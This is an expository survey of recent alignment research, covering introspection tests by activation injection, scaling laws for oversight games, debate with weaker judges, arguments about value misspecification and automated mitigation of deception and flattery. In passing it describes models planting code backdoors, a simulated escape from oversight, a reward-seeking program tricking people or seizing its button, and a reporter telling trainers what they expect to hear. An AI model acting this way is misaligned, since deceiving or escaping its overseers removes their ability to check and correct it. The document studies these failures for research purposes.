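Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, built a known-answer test for introspection. He recorded a model's activations for a word such as "dust", subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. The injected word is the known answer. A response counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, because otherwise it could have noticed the word in its own output.

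With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, and they never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. They were the most capable models in the study, but among the others, success did not closely follow capability. Models trained only to predict text, without further training as assistants, showed no net ability.

The yes/no question fails on smaller models. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found that injecting a concept into a Llama model with 8 billion parameters made it more likely to answer "yes" to any question, including whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. They therefore injected a concept into one of several sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. They also trained models on examples of this task.

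| Llama model | Best setting, five sentences (chance 20%) | Average over settings, ten sentences (chance 10%) | The same average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 20% or less | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| 3 billion | About 65% | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| 8 billion | About 88% | 16.8% | 28.3% |

In the first column of results, success clearly rises with model size. The exact differences are uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives both larger models a best score of 100% with ten sentences. The last column shows that the smallest model could learn the task and had only lacked the training.

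Even a fairly large model can fail because of the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters detected 0.3% of injections, but 39.9% after reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), removing the internal directions associated with refusing requests also improves detection substantially.

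It is less clear that any of this is introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from odd changes to the text they were reading, so they may only detect that something is unusual. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports no effect in eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, though it says this doesn't rule out introspection in other conditions. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the overall evidence mixed. In one experiment it describes, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

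So a failure on a small model could come from its size, its training, the prompt or the form of the question. None of these would justify giving up on self-reports from a frontier model. The successes don't show that such reports are reliable either, since even the best models in Lindsey's study missed about four in five injections.

### Judging a more capable model

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, proposed a curve that explains why weak models can be so uninformative. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it. Each model has one rating for general ability and others for its skill in each role, on the Elo scale used in chess. If the overseer's rating in the game is E<sub>G</sub> and the opponent's is E<sub>H</sub>, the overseer wins with probability

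1 / (1 + 10<sup>(E<sub>H</sub> − E<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>).

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half its games, and one rated 400 points lower wins about one in 11. The researchers suggest that a model's skill in the game stays flat until its general ability reaches some minimum, then rises in a straight line until the model can't play any better.

They checked this with a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a count, and the first to reach 21 wins. A player who says 1, 6, 11 and 16 always wins, because they can respond to any number the opponent adds with one that makes the two add up to 5. They asked language models to write programs for the game and played the programs against each other. The results roughly followed the curve, with no further gains once models had found the winning strategy. Results from models below the minimum ability don't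 show whether a method will improve steeply once models are more able.

In debate, judges improved with general ability on most of the question sets, but debaters did not get better at winning. Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight of a system 400 points more capable in general would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in a game of hidden roles, a search for backdoors in code and a simulated escape. These estimates already allow for oversight in stages, with each trusted model checking a slightly stronger one.

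Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the ability that debate requires. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with a version that had no critic, using macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

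| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in score from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% (code) | +7.3 or +14.0 points, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59% (code) | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52% (code) | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 29% (puzzles) | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% (puzzles) | +14.0 |

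Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither was true of the two pairs that failed. The judge's own success at the problems didn't explain which pairs benefited. With only five pairs, the importance of these two abilities is still a hypothesis, but researchers can measure them separately to test whether a method failed because the models were too weak. If the models have both abilities and the method still fails, the problem is probably the method.

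People seem to benefit from debate more reliably than weaker models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. The debates raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The models had less room to improve because they started with much higher scores.

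### Methods that weaken as models grow

A method can also help less as models get larger. In Hahami and colleagues' experiment, training on the introspection task raised average accuracy by 51 percentage points for the smallest model, 20 for the middle one and less than 12 for the largest. Someone who had developed this training on the smallest model would have greatly overestimated its benefit for the largest.

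*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a cooperative procedure in which the two advisers work through their disagreement together. Cooperation did 6.3% better than debate with the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with two stronger judges, probably because the stronger judges could learn from the conflict. A test with only the weakest judge would have favoured the wrong procedure for the other two.

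Oversight can also weaken because the system being overseen improves. Engels and colleagues' estimates fall further as that system becomes more capable, even if the gap between it and the overseer stays the same. In their backdoor game, general ability helped the model that planted the backdoors more than the one that looked for them. Stronger models planted working backdoors more often, but their working backdoors were no harder to notice.

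### Do language models already have the missing concepts?

Ganguli and colleagues gave their models an ordinary English sentence about bias without defining the term, and relied on concepts the models had learned from human writing. The small reward learners in earlier experiments had no such concepts. The robot arm that learned to spin had no concept of what touching a target was for, and a network that has seen only a few grids can't tell a goal from a patch of colour. If language models already have the relevant human concepts, some of those failures may have little bearing on them.

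Matthew Barnett made a version of this argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). Researchers at MIRI had often cited the complexity of human values as a reason alignment is hard. Barnett doesn't claim they expected AI to be unable to understand those values. He distinguishes understanding them from having a usable function that gives the value of any outcome, since an AI that understands them might still lie or stay silent. He thinks GPT-4 comes close to providing this function, because people can ask it which outcomes are good and it answers about as well as an average person. He concludes that this part of the problem looks easier than MIRI thought, but leaves open whether it is hard to make an AI act on such a function.

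Soares replied that he had never considered it hard to get an AI to understand ethics. He tried to restate Barnett's point as the claim that human values have turned out to be more like "diamond" and less like random noise. Even if that were right, he said, it would only make it easier to choose something worth optimising for, which he put at less than a fifth of the alignment problem. His example of the Jupiter-sized computer supports this reply, because the goal there was as simple as "make diamonds" and he still didn't know how to make a machine pursue it.

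Others in the discussion thought the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked about their values, which GPT-4 can reproduce. MIRI often meant what people would want if they knew and reflected much more, and nobody has an answer key for that.

Barnett's argument also has to account for search. A function can score ordinary outcomes as well as a person and still give its highest score to a terrible outcome that no person has ever judged. Barnett lists a closely related difficulty among those that early writers discussed at length. The spinning arm exploited a reward that had been 96.6% accurate on new comparisons. A language model probably makes fewer mistakes of this kind, but matching average human accuracy on everyday dilemmas doesn't show how the model would rate the most extreme plan among millions.

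David Dalrymple (davidad) makes a stronger claim in *Dialogue*, a conversation about whether goodness is a natural concept. He used to see AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, as strong evidence that an AI can become good at strategy without becoming moral. He still thinks this is possible, but he now believes that the most efficient way to acquire strategic ability in practice involves learning and correcting nearly all human concepts, which makes alignment much easier than he had thought. If he is right, AlphaZero was a misleading simple case because it had no human concepts.

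### "The Standard Analogy"

Zack Davis's *The Standard Analogy* (2024) is a dialogue between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Simplicia accepts an old toy argument that if someone used unlimited computing power to find the simplest program that gets people to press a reward button, a powerful enough program would trick people into pressing the button or seize it. She says she would be terrified if real AI worked like that.

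But she says real training differs in details that matter. A language model gets most of its abilities by imitating human text. Reinforcement learning then strengthens behaviour that has already earned reward, often with a penalty for drifting from the original model, so the model doesn't search through every possible way to get the button pressed. The result seems to work well.

Doomimir answers that of course it would *seem* to, because training selected it for seeming good to people. He complains that Simplicia can explain what goes wrong in toy illustrations but won't see that real systems "suffer from the same fundamental failure modes in a systematically less visible way". She points to progress on a flaw that was once just as hidden. Image classifiers used to give absurd answers when pictures were changed in tiny ways that people couldn't see. After researchers trained classifiers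 on such pictures, the changes needed to fool them became large enough to affect human perception too.

Doomimir doesn't think this kind of progress is nearly enough. If a good future requires 100 bits of precision in an AI's goals, a method that adds only a few bits leaves the chance of success close to zero. Simplicia doubts that so much precision is needed, since a rough copy of human values might preserve much of what matters. Davis has said that Simplicia represents his own views more in this dialogue than in the others in the series.

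Doomimir's complaint can be partly tested, because known rewards make some of the flaws visible. In the experiments with gold rewards described earlier, roughly half of the apparent improvement in small language models was not real, and ordinary users would have had no gold reward to reveal this. So language models share at least one flaw with the toy cases. But the true reward levelled off instead of collapsing, apparently because of the penalty for drifting, which gives some support to Simplicia's point about details. Much of the disagreement between the two characters depends on how many bits of precision a good future needs, which neither result measures.

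### Knowing what people value and acting on it

In the experiments on stereotypes, the 175-billion-parameter model without instructions was more biased than the smaller ones, but it could avoid most of the bias when asked to. It had the knowledge to answer fairly but didn't use it by default. A request was enough to change this, which is encouraging. But requests work only on a model that already tends to follow them, and the models that gave more biased answers when asked to were also following requests.

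A model's correct answers about ethics are good evidence that it has the concepts but weaker evidence about its goals, since a con artist could also pass an ethics exam. But having the concepts may make it easier to train good goals into the model, because training then only has to connect its behaviour to something it already represents.

### May we assume that the simple model is capable?

When people blame failures on weak models, Christiano replies that his simple cases already assume a very capable model. He sees no need to align a model that can't speak a natural language or roughly understand what people want. His Bayes-net predictor, for example, works in a simple way but may represent everything that happens in the vault.

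This is a strong objection to relying only on a model's grasp of human values. The human simulator produces answers people will believe because it understands very well how they think. Improving that understanding would make its answers more convincing, but it would not make training more likely to produce the direct translator.

The reply also applies to self-reports, because asking a model about its internal states is one way of getting a reporter. Even if the model could read those states perfectly, training could still teach it to say what its trainers expect to hear when they can't check the answer.

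In debate, more capable models are better at finding flaws, but that helps only if the judge can check what they say. In one of Christiano's stories, the model's knowledge comes from a search so large that nobody can divide it into pieces for assistants to explain. More skill in debate would not fix that. The problem doesn't arise when the question is whether a program works, because a critic can point to an input on which it fails and the judge can run the program.

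Simple cases are of little use for testing the method of asking a model to avoid stereotypes. The method works if we assume a model that understands stereotypes and does what people ask. If we assume one that ignores requests, the simple case lacks something the method openly requires. Supporters can't claim that the method would make a disobedient model safe, but few would want to claim that.

The reply works only for thought experiments, where Christiano can stipulate that the predictor is capable. We can't assume this of a real network, even one with a billion parameters, so when one fails we have to ask whether a more capable model would fail in the same way. Sometimes it would, even when the model that failed is tiny. The biased version of GAIL would still have failed in its three-state environment with a better network, because the flaw was in the code. The spinning arm is less clear,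 since a learner that already knew what "touch the target" means might have ignored the arm's speed.

### Do fixes found on small models carry over?

Methods that need a capable model are inconvenient to test, because researchers can't try them on small, cheap and fairly harmless ones. A participant in an online discussion of alignment said one virtue of deep learning is that researchers can usually test things at small scale and at a smooth range of sizes between small and large. He thought there might be a problem if alignment needed techniques that work only at the largest scale. Christiano expects successes to carry over to later models more reliably than failures, at least for a model's abilities. He wrote that if the models of 2021 could do a task, later ones probably could too.

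*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tests whether fixes, rather than abilities, carry over from small models to larger ones. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, out of open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and most of their methods trained the small model partly on its own outputs. For each behaviour, the researchers then applied a leading method to a larger model and measured the result on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

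The improvement carried over to the larger models in all ten cases. These models had between 1.8 and 4.7 times as many parameters, and several came from a different developer, so the fixes did not depend on one family of models. In conversations of one, three or five turns with an automated auditor, the fixed models also did better than the originals on almost every type of behaviour. These conversations are better evidence than the unseen benchmark, because the researchers had used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods.

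But the largest model in this comparison had 14 billion parameters. The agents also improved models with 32 and 72 billion parameters and an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, after running new searches on those models. With about 2,400 training examples, Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the early version's safety gap in the automated audits, compared with 72% for the released model. So the search also works on a near-frontier model, but this doesn't show that a fix found on a small model would work there.

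We would expect so few examples to be enough if the early version already had most of the concepts it needed, as davidad suggests. But it had also received some alignment training before the experiment, and the search had optimised for the same kind of audit that produced the score. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.
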